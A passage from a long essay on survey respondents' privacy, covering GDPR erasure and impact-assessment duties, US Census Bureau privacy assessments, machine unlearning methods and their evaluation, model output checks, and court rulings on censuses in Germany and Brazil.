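Article 11 of the GDPR covers cases where a controller holds personal data but cannot tell which records belong to whom. The controller does not have to collect extra information just to identify people who want to use their rights. If it can show that it cannot identify them, the rights in Articles 15 to 20, including erasure, do not apply unless the person supplies enough information to be found. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complains in *Article 11 GDPR processing data that does not require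 identification* that organisations misread the provision as a reason to turn people away. Neither Article 11 nor these rights apply to a truly anonymous file.

The commuter knows her age, her job, her bus ride and most of the other answers in her row, which is more than any stranger knows. She may well be able to identify her row if the Bureau chose it for the public sample and did not alter it too much. But to have it removed, she would have to send her name and her survey answers to someone who until then had neither.

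Deleting her row from a new edition of the file could also make her easier to find, because anyone who kept the old edition could compare the two and see which row was missing. If the ex-husband in the earlier example heard that the dentist had asked to be removed, he could search the handful of missing rows instead of 1% of the population, and she would probably be the only dentist among them. An office could hide her a little better by removing many people at once or drawing a fresh sample, but the old edition would still contain her.

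Comparing editions of a dataset is useful when the deleted material does not need to be protected from readers. In 2024 the German non-profit LAION reissued LAION-5B, its index of billions of web images, without links to suspected child abuse material, and suggested that people with older copies use the differences to find and remove those links. For survey records, the same comparison would draw attention to the people who had asked for privacy.

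A publisher cannot make other people delete their copies. On 31 January 2025, for example, US federal agencies took down web pages and data to comply with President Trump's orders on gender and diversity. The CDC removed material including the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, which asks high school students about drugs, violence, sex and sexual identity. But archivists had already been copying federal data, and within a week Harvard Law School's Library Innovation Lab released an archive of more than 311,000 datasets from the government's data portal. The CDC restored much of the material it had removed after a federal judge ordered it to in February.

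No respondent had asked for the takedown, and most researchers were relieved that it failed. The archivists' copies protected public access to information that the government wanted to withdraw for political reasons. But those copies would also remain if a respondent withdrew consent, and archivists can't easily build a system that prevents political removals while still honoring respondents' requests. Students answer the youth survey anonymously, so there was never a list that anyone could have used to find a particular student's record.

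Withdrawn machine-learning datasets have also stayed in use, often under other names. In 2020 researchers at MIT withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after critics found slurs among its labels, and asked people to delete their copies. CIFAR-10, a labelled set of 60,000 of those images, remained one of the most popular benchmarks in the field. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), cited by Fabris and colleagues, studied three datasets of faces and pedestrians and identified derivative datasets and models as a source of ethical problems. Adult is also a derivative dataset, drawn from the Census Bureau's March 1994 file, so deleting that file would not affect anyone who uses Adult.

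Under Article 17(2) of the GDPR, a controller that has published personal data and must erase them has to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell others who are processing the data about the request, but it doesn't have to succeed. Article 19 requires it to notify each recipient of the erasure unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A data archive that registers its users could email them, but an office that lets anyone download the file without registering doesn't know whom to contact.

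The EDPB therefore concentrates on what controllers tell people before processing starts. Controllers should explain that nobody will be able to retrieve their data from an aggregated dataset after anonymisation, and should not imply that data will be anonymous when they will only be coded. For coded files, the EDPB wants contracts that require the original office to help recipients find the record of anyone who exercises their rights. These demands are reasonable, but they work much better for restricted microdata than for public files.

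### After a model has been trained

Even if the commuter somehow identified her row and the laboratory deleted it, the laboratory's income classifier would still reflect her answers very slightly. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove that influence without retraining the classifier from scratch.

Starting again is the standard against which researchers judge everything else. Let D be the training data, r her record, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. Training usually involves some randomness, so the definition compares probabilities. Unlearning is exact if, for every set of possible models S,

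P(U produces a model in S) = P(A, trained on D without r, produces a model in S)

Retraining without her row satisfies this by definition. Retraining the boosted trees that Ding and colleagues fitted to survey records takes so little computation that a laboratory has little excuse for not doing it. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, deleting her stored row is enough. Kenfack and colleagues, whose model was not trained on ACS records, could drop her from their worked examples and test questions without changing the model, though they would have to recompute their scores.

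Retraining a large neural network for every request would take far too much computation. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) proposed an exact method that requires less, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions, for example by majority vote. If someone withdraws, the developer retrains only the model trained on that person's record.

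An 80% training set from ACSIncome has 1,331,600 rows, which can be split into 20 shards of 66,580. One withdrawal then means retraining on 5% of the data. Slicing reduces the work a little further. The developer adds each shard's data in stages and saves a copy of the model after each stage, then restarts from the last copy saved before the withdrawn row was added. With R equal slices, and a model that trains at each stage on all the data added so far, this takes on average (2R + 1) ÷ 3R of the computation needed to retrain the whole shard, which never falls below two-thirds. Bourtoule and colleagues measured total speed-ups of 4.63 times on shopping records and 2.45 times on images of house numbers.

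The savings shrink quickly if many people withdraw at once. The expected share of S shards that K random requests will hit is 1 − (1 − 1/S)^K. For 20 shards, that gives:

| Requests handled together | Expected share of shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

If one respondent in a thousand withdrew, the developer would have about 1,300 requests, and SISA would save almost no retraining unless he used far more shards. More shards would make each model worse, particularly for small groups. A minority with 200 people in the training data would have about ten in each of the 20 shards, too few for any model to learn much about them. Exact unlearning could therefore harm the small groups that fairness benchmarks are meant to study.

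Records are easier to remove from tree models. In *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (2021), Brophy and Lowd stored counts at the branches of each tree to check whether removing a record would change a split, and rebuilt only the parts that changed. In tests that included the Adult dataset, this method deleted records orders of magnitude faster than full retraining, with little or no loss of accuracy. Unlearning is therefore more or less solved for the models people usually train on survey tables, provided someone knows which row to delete.

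Removing records from language models is much harder. Developers can't afford to retrain the models and can't split up the training text without weakening them, so they use approximate unlearning instead. The simplest version runs training backwards on the unwanted text, which makes the model less likely to produce it, while continuing to train on other text to preserve the rest of what the model learned. The result should resemble a model that was never trained on the unwanted text. Formally, researchers replace the equals sign above with the e^ε bound from differential privacy, sometimes allowing a small probability of failure.

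Under this definition, a model trained with differential privacy already meets the bound for any one person, so the developer can honour her withdrawal without changing the model. She might still feel that he had ignored her. The guarantee weakens as more people withdraw. With ε = 0.1, the bound is a factor of about 1.1 for one withdrawal, but e², or about 7.4, for 20.

Most approximate unlearning methods come with no proof that they remove a record's influence, so they can only be tested. The usual test is a membership inference attack on the deleted records, ideally with a comparison to models retrained without them. This test is far too easy to pass on survey data. The attack described earlier on an Adult classifier barely beat guessing before any records were unlearned, so a method that did nothing would have scored almost perfectly.

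In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested unlearning with attacks tailored to each record instead of one attack for all of them. They found that earlier tests had overestimated how much protection unlearning gives. Unlearning also made some of the remaining records more vulnerable, so one person's withdrawal could expose someone else's data.

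Another way to test unlearning is to plant records with a known effect, unlearn them and check whether the effect disappears. Pawelczyk and colleagues did this in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025), and the approximate methods they tried on image classifiers and language models failed to remove the effect, even with a large compute budget. Ordinary survey records might be easier to remove, since planted records are designed to do damage. But an advantage of planting records is that the tester knows what successful removal would look like.

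Unlearned text can also come back. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues compressed language models that had unlearned some material by storing their numbers less precisely, a routine way to make models smaller. Models that had unlearned by methods designed to keep them useful retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before compression and 83% after it. The methods had apparently changed the models so little that rounding undid most of the change. For a chatbot that has memorised the first rows of Adult, a filter on its output might do as much good, and would give a more accurate picture of what the developer had achieved.

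### Objecting without being identifiable

There is a respectable case that revoking consent and removing records matter little once the records are anonymised. If nobody can tell which row is the commuter's, the row cannot embarrass her or make her lose a job. Removing it would barely change a model's predictions about her, but it would cost the office money and could draw attention to her or bias the file. On this view, an office should spend its effort on disclosure control, and legislators should deal with harmful models by banning harmful uses.

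People can object to how their records are used even when they don't fear exposure. In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood to university researchers for what they understood to be diabetes research. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancestral migrations, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. Removing names from the samples would not have resolved the complaint. Arizona State University settled in 2010, paid $700,000 and returned the remaining samples.

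A survey row is less intimate than blood, and a fairness benchmark is less offensive than research that disputes a people's origins. But the commuter could reasonably say that she answered the survey so that her town would get a clinic, and that she does not want to help a company build software for landlords. Her objection holds even if her row makes no difference, just as a person may refuse to sign a petition she disagrees with even though one signature never decides anything. Her complaint is stronger than a volunteer's because the law required her to answer.

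This reply justifies letting people refuse a use, but it doesn't show that they need to be able to revoke consent later. Someone who fears exposure may have good reason to act years afterwards, when a new way of identifying people appears, but someone who objects to the use itself usually knows this as soon as she hears about it. A box on the form to opt out of the public file would meet most objections of the second kind at the only point when the office can fully act on them. It would not help people who change their minds or who could not have imagined the use, such as CPS respondents in 1994, who could not have been expected to have a view on chatbots.

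For those people, the remaining option is to limit how long and how widely the records circulate. An office could offer detailed records only on its own servers, as Denmark does, and apply withdrawals to each new project. Researchers would lose the convenience that made Adult and folktables popular, and outsiders would find it harder to check their results. Those are major drawbacks for a right that few people may use, but the restrictions would also better protect everyone else in the file from being identified.

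## What privacy and data protection impact assessments cover

A respondent cannot get her record back once the Census Bureau has published it, so it matters whether anyone considered the effects on her beforehand. The Bureau publishes one privacy impact assessment (PIA) for the ACS and another for a group of surveys that includes the CPS. Ding and colleagues cited neither in their datasheet, but doing so would not have helped them much, because both assessments are about the confidential files and neither mentions public use microdata.

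### The American and European duties

Section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002 requires a federal agency to write a privacy impact assessment (PIA) before it develops or buys technology that handles identifiable information, or starts collecting such information electronically from ten or more people. OMB's guidance on the Act (2003) lists what the assessment must cover. The duty in Article 35 of the GDPR depends on risk instead of on new technology or a new collection.

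| | US PIA | GDPR DPIA |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | New technology or a new electronic collection that handles identifiable information | Processing likely to put people at high risk |
| Contents | What the agency collects, why, how it will use it, who receives it, chances to refuse or consent, security, Privacy Act status | Description and purposes, necessity and proportionality, risks to people, measures against those risks |
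| Who else takes part | The chief information officer or an equivalent official reviews it | The data protection officer advises, and the controller seeks the views of the people concerned "where appropriate" |
| If high risk remains | No duty to consult a regulator | The controller must consult the regulator before starting |
| Publication | Normally required | Not required |

The European assessment is more demanding because the controller has to justify the processing as well as describe it, although OMB does expect agencies to discuss alternatives for major systems. But a controller does not have to publish its DPIA, so outsiders can often learn more about the Census Bureau's reasoning than about a European office's.

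Some of OMB's definitions make the American duty narrower than the Act's wording suggests. The Act covers any information from which someone could reasonably infer a person's identity, directly or indirectly. OMB quotes this in a footnote, but its own definition counts indirect identification only where the agency "intends to identify specific individuals". The Census Bureau does not intend to identify anyone in PUMS, so under OMB's definition the duty does not cover the file, even if someone who knows a respondent could easily find her in it. Under the Act's definition, whether the duty covers the file would depend on how well disclosure control protected respondents from being identified.

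OMB also defines an individual as a citizen or a lawful permanent resident. The ACS covers residents regardless of immigration status, so some rows in ACSMobility, which has a citizenship column, describe people the Bureau has no duty to consider in a PIA. Agencies may choose to include everyone, and the Bureau does not distinguish by citizenship or residency status in its own assessments.

One of the changes that call for a new PIA is "new public access", by which OMB means adding a password or another login check to a system that members of the public use. Despite its name, the term does not refer to releasing a public file.

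Under Article 35(1) of the GDPR, which the British legislation website reproduces in *Data protection impact assessment*, the controller must assess processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people's "rights and freedoms". The British version, *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation*, lists three cases that always need an assessment:

- extensive automated profiling that leads to decisions with serious effects on people;
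- large-scale use of special categories of data, such as race or health, or of criminal records;
- systematic monitoring of a public place on a large scale.

An office that holds the race and disability status of several hundred thousand people clearly meets the condition on special categories. Under regulators' guidance, which the EDPB has endorsed, any two of nine further warning signs are normally enough to require an assessment. Using survey records to train models would show at least three of them, since the data are sensitive, the scale is large and some of the people are vulnerable. The ACS, for example, interviews residents of nursing homes, shelters and federal prisons.

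If the assessment shows a high risk that the controller cannot reduce, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the regulator before going ahead. The regulator has eight weeks to give written advice, can extend that deadline by six weeks, and can prohibit the processing.

### The exception for processing based on law

Article 35(10) seems well suited to statistical offices. In the EU wording, which DATUREX reprints, a controller acting under a legal obligation or a public task can skip the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) if the law it acts under regulates the specific operation and legislators already carried out a DPIA when they adopted that law. Member states can still require a separate one.

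An act that requires a statistical office to publish statistics does not regulate the release of person-level records for model training. An act from before 2018 is also unlikely to have had a data protection impact assessment. Portugal's regulator fined the country's statistical office over its 2021 census, partly because of a missing assessment. A software company that relies on its legitimate interests cannot use the exception.

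The British wording, in Eduverse's *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation*, drops the condition that the law must regulate the specific operation. The processing itself must still have been assessed as part of a general impact assessment that domestic law requires.

National regulators in the EU keep their own lists of processing that needs a DPIA. The Digital Omnibus would replace these with a common list, according to Herzog's *European Commission Introduced Digital Regulations Amendments* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's proposal. The EDPB would also publish a list of processing that needs no assessment, and develop a template and a method for the whole EU. The details would matter a lot for survey respondents. A template with a heading for people outside the dataset would make offices think about the rejected tenant, but putting official statistics on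 the exempt list would let offices stop writing assessments. The European Parliament has not agreed its position on the package, so the national lists still apply.

### The Census Bureau's assessment of the ACS

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Associate Directorate for Decennial Census Programs (ADDCP)* (2023) is a 15-page form, much of it checkboxes, about the computer system that holds the ACS. The Bureau ticks name, address, date of birth, citizenship and salary among the data the system holds, and lists other federal agencies and commercial data brokers as sources in addition to respondents.

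The Bureau says that people cannot decline to provide their information because the survey is mandatory, and it cites the fines in section 221 of Title 13. It also says that people have no opportunity to consent to particular uses. Instead, it says, it tells respondents that it will use their answers for statistical purposes only and that they may "decline to respond to any particular survey question".

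These answers are hard to reconcile. Section 221 punishes people for refusing to answer questions, and anyone who skipped every question would have declined the survey. The Bureau probably means that it accepts incomplete forms in practice, but the letter to households says only that the law requires them to respond. Skipping a question is also a poor substitute for consenting to a particular use of the answer. The Pennsylvania commuter could keep her bus ride out of PUMS only by keeping it out of the transport statistics as well.

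The Bureau says people can review and update their information because they can look over their answers while filling in the form. Any form that people fill in themselves would meet that standard.

In the section on sharing, the Bureau ticks "within the bureau" and leaves the boxes for the public and the private sector empty. That is correct if PUMS contains no identifiable information, because the section covers only identifiable information. But the assessment therefore omits the one release that makes respondents' individual answers available to the public. The Bureau describes the survey's output as "aggregated statistical data", and its account of how records move through the system ends with edited datasets for its own staff. It does not mention swapping, sampling or top-coding, which come later in the process.

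The Bureau rates the possible harm from improper access or disclosure as high, meaning "severe or catastrophic", and notes that a breach could affect about 3.58 million households a year. The only threat it analyses is a malicious or careless employee. Its protections are training, encryption, firewalls and access controls. These suit the confidential file, whose theft would be far worse than anything a stranger could do with PUMS, but they are irrelevant to PUMS itself, which anyone may download. The Bureau concludes that the assessment requires no changes to its processes or technology.

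An earlier form, the U.S. Census Bureau's 2021 *Privacy Threshold Analysis for the American Community Survey Office*, helps to explain why. The form determines whether a system needs a privacy impact assessment (PIA). Officials answered that the system supports no activity that might raise privacy concerns. The form's examples of such activities are audio recordings, video surveillance, building entry readers and electronic purchases, which would not naturally bring a public data file to mind. Officials also answered that the context in which the Bureau uses the data would not raise the impact rating, but context of use is one of the reasons for the high rating in the 2023 assessment. According to the 2021 form, staff use names and addresses for editing, imputation (misprinted as "amputation") and geography.

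The Bureau has since replaced the 2023 assessment. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Census Bureau Privacy Impact Assessments (PIAs)* lists a version approved on 23 July 2025, and an older copy of the list has one approved on 22 July 2024. The newer versions may give different answers, but the questions are probably the same, because the U.S. Census Bureau's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Office of the Chief Information Officer (OCIO)* (2026), which an official signed in February 2026, still uses a template from January 2021. That template predates Ding and colleagues' introduction of folktables.

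### The assessment of the voluntary surveys

One PIA covers the CPS and dozens of other surveys. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Associate Directorate for Demographic Programs (DEMO)* (2023) lists 42 approval numbers for data collections on subjects from housing to crime. People can refuse these surveys or skip questions, but again they cannot consent to particular uses, because the Bureau collects the data for statistical purposes. In this PIA, the Bureau says people cannot review their records, though CPS respondents can check an answer with the interviewer, much as ACS respondents can check a form.

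The Survey of Income and Program Participation, which interviews the same people repeatedly, offers one small exception on consent. A respondent can refuse to let the Bureau carry her identifiable information forward into the next interview, while her answers stay in the dataset for the interview in which she gave them. This shows that the Bureau can record a preference about a particular use and act on it without discarding the answers. A box for opting out of the public file would need much the same procedures.

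These records are shared more widely than ACS records. Bureau of Labor Statistics staff can see CPS records on a Census Bureau server after taking the same oath of confidentiality as Census employees, and the Census Bureau sends some health and education survey files to the agencies that sponsor them. Like the ACS assessment, this one does not cover public files, except for an entry in the "other" box that a disclosure review board approves publications. That box is empty in the ACS assessment. The discussion of threats is nearly identical in the two assessments.

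| Subject | ACS assessment, 2023 | Voluntary surveys assessment, 2023 | Would a DPIA have to cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public microdata | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though a board approves publications | Yes, while the office is preparing the file from personal data |
| Research access | One phrase on approved research | Access for sponsoring agencies | Yes |
| Machine learning | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | If the office expects it and it adds to the risk |
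| Harm to groups | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Disputed |

### Missing guidance on AI

An executive order of October 2023 told OMB to ask the public how it should revise its guidance on privacy impact assessments, and the request appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on 30 January 2024. ExecutiveGov's *OMB Seeks Public Comments on Privacy Impact Assessments* reported that OMB wanted ideas for using the assessments to reduce privacy risks from AI. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

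The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the remaining guidance. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 12 experts identified ten privacy risks from AI. Among them are that AI can re-identify people by combining datasets, that developers can repurpose data collected for something else, and that data are hard to remove from a system once they are in it. GAO found that OMB does not tell agencies how to account for such risks in PIAs, and recommended that OMB fill the gaps in its guidance or help agencies share what they know. OMB did not comment.

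GAO was concerned with agencies' own use of AI, so even if OMB accepted every recommendation, the Census Bureau might not have to consider outsiders who train models on PUMS. The AI impact assessments that OMB has required since April 2025 for "high-impact" uses are also limited to agencies' own use. These assessments must cover effects on civil rights as well as privacy, which makes them the closest thing in federal practice to an assessment of harm to groups. A federal housing agency that screened applicants with an income model would probably have to write one, but a private landlord using the same model would not.

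### Assessments in other countries

Australia offers a useful comparison, because one census privacy assessment there led to a change of plan and a later one led to a public dispute. In 2005 the Australian Bureau of Statistics wanted to link people's records between censuses. It commissioned an outside consultant to assess the privacy risks, held a public consultation, and cut the plan from the whole population to a 5% sample. In 2015 it assessed a plan to keep names and addresses from the 2016 census for longer. This time its own staff wrote the assessment, rated the risks as very low and finished shortly before Christmas. Few people noticed until August 2016, when several senators said around census day that they would withhold their names. A Senate committee later recommended that outsiders carry out future census assessments and that the Bureau publish them at least a year before the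 census.

The difference between the two Australian assessments is relevant to public files, although neither assessment was about one. An outsider with time to consult people found something to change. An office that assesses its own finished plan tends to find nothing to change, as also happened in the two American assessments.

Statistics Canada uses a generic privacy impact assessment for most of its surveys and writes supplements for those with unusual risks. This is a reasonable way to save work, as long as someone asks whether model training is an unusual risk. A separate committee decides whether the agency can release a public microdata file, but its role is to judge whether readers could identify respondents, so it is not an obvious place to raise that question.

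New Zealand does more to consider effects on groups, though outside its privacy assessments. Researchers who want to use Stats NZ's linked records have to consider the Ngā Tikanga Paihere framework, which draws on Māori principles and covers who will benefit from a project, who might be harmed and whether the researchers have involved the communities they are studying. A project can fail to satisfy the framework even if nobody could identify any individual in the data. The framework works because researchers have to apply for access, and no equivalent check is possible for someone who downloads folktables.

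### Who reviews the published file

At the Census Bureau, the published file goes through disclosure review. Staff who want to release a file describe it to the review board, including the smallest area it identifies, any rare characteristics and any outside files an intruder could match to it. The board can approve the release, refuse it or ask for changes. As APDU explains, a June 2026 order limits the methods the Bureau can use, which narrows the board's choices. Outsiders rarely see the board's reasoning, and often see only an approval number printed in the finished paper.

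British statisticians also use intruder tests, in which volunteers try to find themselves or people they know in a planned data release. These tests have an advantage over calculations about strangers because volunteers can draw on private knowledge, such as what a former spouse would know.

Many offices organise these decisions with the Five Safes, a framework that divides safe access into five parts. Felix Ritchie and colleagues developed it at the UK's Office for National Statistics in the early 2000s.

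| | Restricted microdata | Public use microdata |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | A panel approves each use | Any use |
| Safe people | Trained researchers who sign an agreement | Anyone |
| Safe settings | A secure server or room | Any computer |
| Safe data | No names, but a lot of detail | Heavily altered records |
| Safe outputs | Staff check results before they leave | No check |

A public file keeps only one of the five protections, the treatment of the data. This treatment can protect reasonably well against identification, but it cannot control how the data are used. A panel can refuse a researcher who applies for restricted records to build a tenant-screening tool, but nobody can refuse a landlord who downloads PUMS for the same purpose.

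### Checking models before they leave

Safe outputs used to mean tables and regression results. A trained checker can see that a table cell describes two people, but she cannot check a model with a million parameters by reading it. In 2022, GRAIMATTER, a British project led from the University of Dundee, made recommendations on how secure environments should handle researchers' requests to take trained models out.

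Nearest-neighbour classifiers and some support vector machines need very little analysis because they store real records, so releasing the model releases the records. For other models, the risk depends on the settings. A single decision tree trained on 48,842 records, the size of the Adult dataset, has at most 1,024 end points, or leaves, if it allows ten yes-or-no splits in a row. With 1,024 leaves, each would hold about 48 people on average. With 16 splits, the tree can have 65,536 leaves, which is more than the number of people. A leaf might then hold only one person, such as a widowed dentist, and anyone who read the tree could see her income class. Requiring at least ten people in every leaf would prevent this, usually with little loss of accuracy.

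The GRAIMATTER team therefore recommended dealing with the problem before training as well as after. They built versions of common modelling tools that warn researchers about risky settings, and programs that attack a finished model to see what it reveals. They also recommended agreements that bind whoever receives the model, because new attacks might appear after its release.

SACRO, a follow-up project in 2023, built this into a routine for checking outputs. Researchers work as usual, but the commands they use test each result against the environment's rules, such as a minimum number of people in each table cell. The software marks each result as pass, fail or review, and the researcher can change the result or explain why an exception is safe. A human checker makes the final decision. For models, the tools run membership inference attacks and look for structural problems, such as decision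 tree leaves with very few people. A laboratory could include the results in the evidence the EDPB expects from a developer who claims a model is anonymous.

These checks are a clear improvement on having an official look through a file of numbers, but they test only whether a model reveals its training records. A tenant-screening model with large leaves and no memorised rows would pass, so the project panel has to catch it at the start.

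### Whether anonymous data need an assessment

The case against a DPIA for a public file is that the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, and a statistical office releases only files it considers anonymous. On this view, people who later use the file are responsible for what they do with it, and they can write their own assessment if they use it to process an applicant's details. Offices also publish many products, and paperwork for the harmless ones would take time away from disclosure control.

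To make an anonymous survey file, an office starts with names, addresses and answers, then removes, groups, samples and alters them. All of that is processing of personal data, as the EDPB recognises when it asks for a legal basis for anonymisation. If the anonymisation fails, the harm comes from that processing, so it makes little sense to avoid a DPIA by assuming success. The office also has to decide whether the file is anonymous, and a DPIA is a good place to record the evidence. This need not take much work, because Article 35(1) allows one assessment for a set of similar operations. An office could write one for a yearly series and revise it when something changed.

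Harm to groups is more difficult to assess. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army tables showing how many Japanese Americans lived in small areas of the West Coast, and the army used them to plan the removal of those people from their homes. The tables contained no names, so a modern disclosure review that checks only whether a reader could identify an individual might have passed many of them.

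Article 35 does not make clear whether it covers such harm, because its wording changes partway through. The duty to carry out a DPIA arises from risks to "natural persons", a term that includes a tenant who never answered a survey. But the assessment itself must cover risks to "data subjects", the people whose data the controller is processing. A lawyer for the office would say that this excludes the tenant. The better answer is that the office should include her anyway, because the phrase refers back to the wider duty and because nobody else is likely to consider her before the file is released. But this argument rests on good practice as much as law, and a regulator might not enforce it.

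The same argument is harder to make under American law. A PIA covers information in identifiable form, and OMB does not ask agencies to consider people outside the system. But OMB does tell them to consider the whole life cycle of information, including its disclosure, so the Census Bureau could discuss how it makes PUMS in its existing ACS assessment without a change in the law.

### A sketch of a DPIA for a training file

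Suppose a statistical office in a European country of 10 million people runs a voluntary labour survey. It interviews 200,000 people a year and plans to publish half of the records, with 60 variables each, on its website. It knows from earlier files that machine-learning researchers will be among the main users.

In the description section of the assessment, the office would have to set out who collects the answers, how it turns them into a public file and who is likely to use it. It should name model training, including by companies, as an expected use, because an office that advertises its data as ready for AI can foresee it. It should also say what respondents have been told and seek the views of some of them, which it could do by asking households already in its sample.

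**Necessity.** Economists may need all 60 variables, but they can apply to use them on a secure server. Benchmark users need far fewer, because no folktables task uses more than 21 columns. The office could publish a small file for teaching and testing and restrict access to the full one. Twenty columns can still single out most people, so the smaller file would do more to reduce the harm from a successful match than to prevent one.

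**Risks to individuals.** The most dangerous intruder is someone who knows that the respondent took part. If three other people in the country share the traits he knows, the formula used earlier for the dentist gives the figures in the top row below. The other rows show the effect of grouping ages and jobs more broadly, so that 19 others share her traits, and then of also publishing only a fifth of the responses. All the figures assume that he knows her traits exactly and that the office has not altered them in the data.

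| Version of the file | Chance that she is in it | Chance that hers is the only matching row | If one row matches, chance it is hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of responses, 3 others like her | 50% | 49% | 97% |
| Half of responses, 19 others like her | 50% | 41% | 84% |
| A fifth of responses, 19 others like her | 20% | 19% | 77% |

Publishing fewer records protects a survey respondent mainly by making it more likely that her record is left out. If her record is included, an acquaintance can still be fairly confident of having found it.

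**Risks to groups.** A company could train a model on the file to predict unemployment from age, nationality and household type, and a landlord could use the model to reject applicants who resemble people who lose their jobs. The harm to a rejected applicant is serious, but its likelihood is hard to estimate. The file may add little to the risk, because landlords can already buy scores based on commercial data.

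The smaller file also carries a risk. A minority that makes up 0.3% of the population would have about 120 rows in it, compared with about 300 in the planned file. Models trained on the smaller file would be less accurate for those people, and fairness researchers would find it harder to detect the problem. The smaller file best protects individuals in the minority but is worse for the minority as a group, so the office should say which risk it has put first and why.

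To protect individuals, the office could release the smaller file after an intruder test and add a box to the form for opting out of publication. To protect groups, it could forbid users to make decisions about particular people with models trained on the file, and require them to include the terms with every copy. It could publish a datasheet that warns about small groups and quotes the survey notice. It could also keep variables such as nationality on the secure server, where a panel approves each project and staff check each model. Withholding such variables would make the public file less useful for fairness research, so withholding every sensitive column is a poor default.

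If the office puts the original 60-variable file on an open website, the remaining risk to people whose participation is known looks high, and the office should consult the regulator before release. If it releases the smaller file and the intruder test goes well, it could reasonably decide that consultation is unnecessary. The risk to groups would remain either way, because copies lose their terms of use and the office has no practical way to find the landlord.

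Article 35(11) requires a review when the risk changes. A new tool for re-identifying people would be a reason for a review, as would evidence that companies were using the file to score applicants. The office could not recall the copies already in circulation, but it could change the next year's file.

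## Court rulings and enforcement against statistical offices

A statistical office that skips an impact assessment, or leaves the main risk out of one, may face no scrutiny unless somebody complains. People have complained in Germany, Brazil, Portugal, Canada and Australia, mostly about censuses and about records that statistical offices wanted to take from companies. These disputes all concerned information that officials could still trace to individuals, and none involved a published file or machine learning. But judges and regulators had to decide what an office owes to people who cannot refuse, and their answers apply to the records from which offices make public files.

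### The German census judgment

West Germany planned a compulsory census for 1983, with questions on housing, work, education, religion and commuting. Opponents challenged it in the Federal Constitutional Court before anyone had received a form. The Court usually waits until officials have applied a law to somebody, but it heard these complaints early because the census would reach the whole population within a very short time.

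The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) established a right to "informational self-determination", which gives people the authority in principle to decide how others use their personal data. The Court derived this right from the constitution's protection of human dignity and personality. It reasoned that people who cannot tell what others know about them will censor themselves, for example by staying away from a political meeting. It added that no piece of personal data is insignificant any more, because computers can combine records so easily.

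Legislators may restrict the right for an overriding public interest, through a clear and proportionate law with safeguards. How clear the law must be depends on whether the state wants the data for administration or for statistics. If the state collects data to run a tax or benefit system, the law must specify the purpose precisely, and officials may not store the data for purposes not yet defined.

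Nobody can list every future use of a census, so the Court accepted that a statistical office may collect answers for many purposes and keep them for later ones, but it required other protections in return. The office must keep answers strictly confidential, store names and addresses separately and delete them as soon as possible. It must also make the records effectively anonymous and guard against re-identification. Legislators must consider whether a question could stigmatise people and whether anonymous collection would do just as well. The state may compel people to answer only if it meets these conditions.

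On this reasoning, confidentiality and anonymisation take the place of consent, so much depends on disclosure control. If someone can identify the dentist in a published file, the office has failed to provide the protection that justified making her answer.

The Court upheld the questions themselves but struck down most of the rules on sharing the answers.

| Section 9 of the census law | Who could receive individual records | What the office had to remove | Ruling |
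|---|---|---|---|
| Subsection 1 | Municipalities, to correct their population registers | Neither names nor addresses | Void |
| Subsection 2 | Federal and state authorities, and bodies they designated | Names, and in some cases religion | Void |
| Subsection 3 | Municipalities, for planning and environmental protection | Names and religion | Void |
| Subsection 4 | Public officials and people of equivalent status, for science | Names, addresses and religion | Upheld |

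Subsection 1 allowed officials to use the same answers to count people and to correct official records about them. The Court considered these two purposes incompatible. Legislators had tried to solve this by forbidding officials to use the information against the person who gave it, but the Court held that such a ban was not enough. Section 8(c) of Title 13 of the United States Code contains a similar ban, and the judgment is a good reason not to rely on that ban alone.

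Under subsections 2 and 3, citizens could not tell whether the recipients would use their answers for statistics or for administration. The Court also did not accept the removal of names as a safeguard, because the recipients could easily have worked out whose records they had.

The Court allowed sharing for science because researchers are generally not interested in the individual. That reason fits Ding and colleagues, but not a landlord screening tenants. The law also let only officials and people of similar status receive these records, and they could use them only for the purpose of the transfer. The judgment therefore supports something like restricted microdata. The Court also saw no objection to statistical offices giving anonymised data to other public bodies, but it did not consider a file that anyone can download.

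The Court's justification for compulsion also depended on the evidence then available. It accepted that a voluntary sample survey would produce too many errors to replace the census, but told legislators to reconsider as methods improved. The results of Canada's voluntary survey in 2011 are the kind of evidence they would need. Germany eventually held its census in 1987, under a revised law.

### Brazil's telephone records

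The German judgment came up again in Brazil in 2020. The Covid-19 pandemic had stopped face-to-face interviews, and the national statistics office, IBGE, wanted to continue its household surveys by telephone. On 17 April President Jair Bolsonaro issued a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once and lapses unless Congress approves it. *Medida Provisória nº 954, de 17 de abril de 2020* (Presidência da República, 2020) required telephone companies to give IBGE the name, number and address of every customer. IBGE could use the list only for official statistics interviews, and had to keep it confidential and delete it after the emergency.

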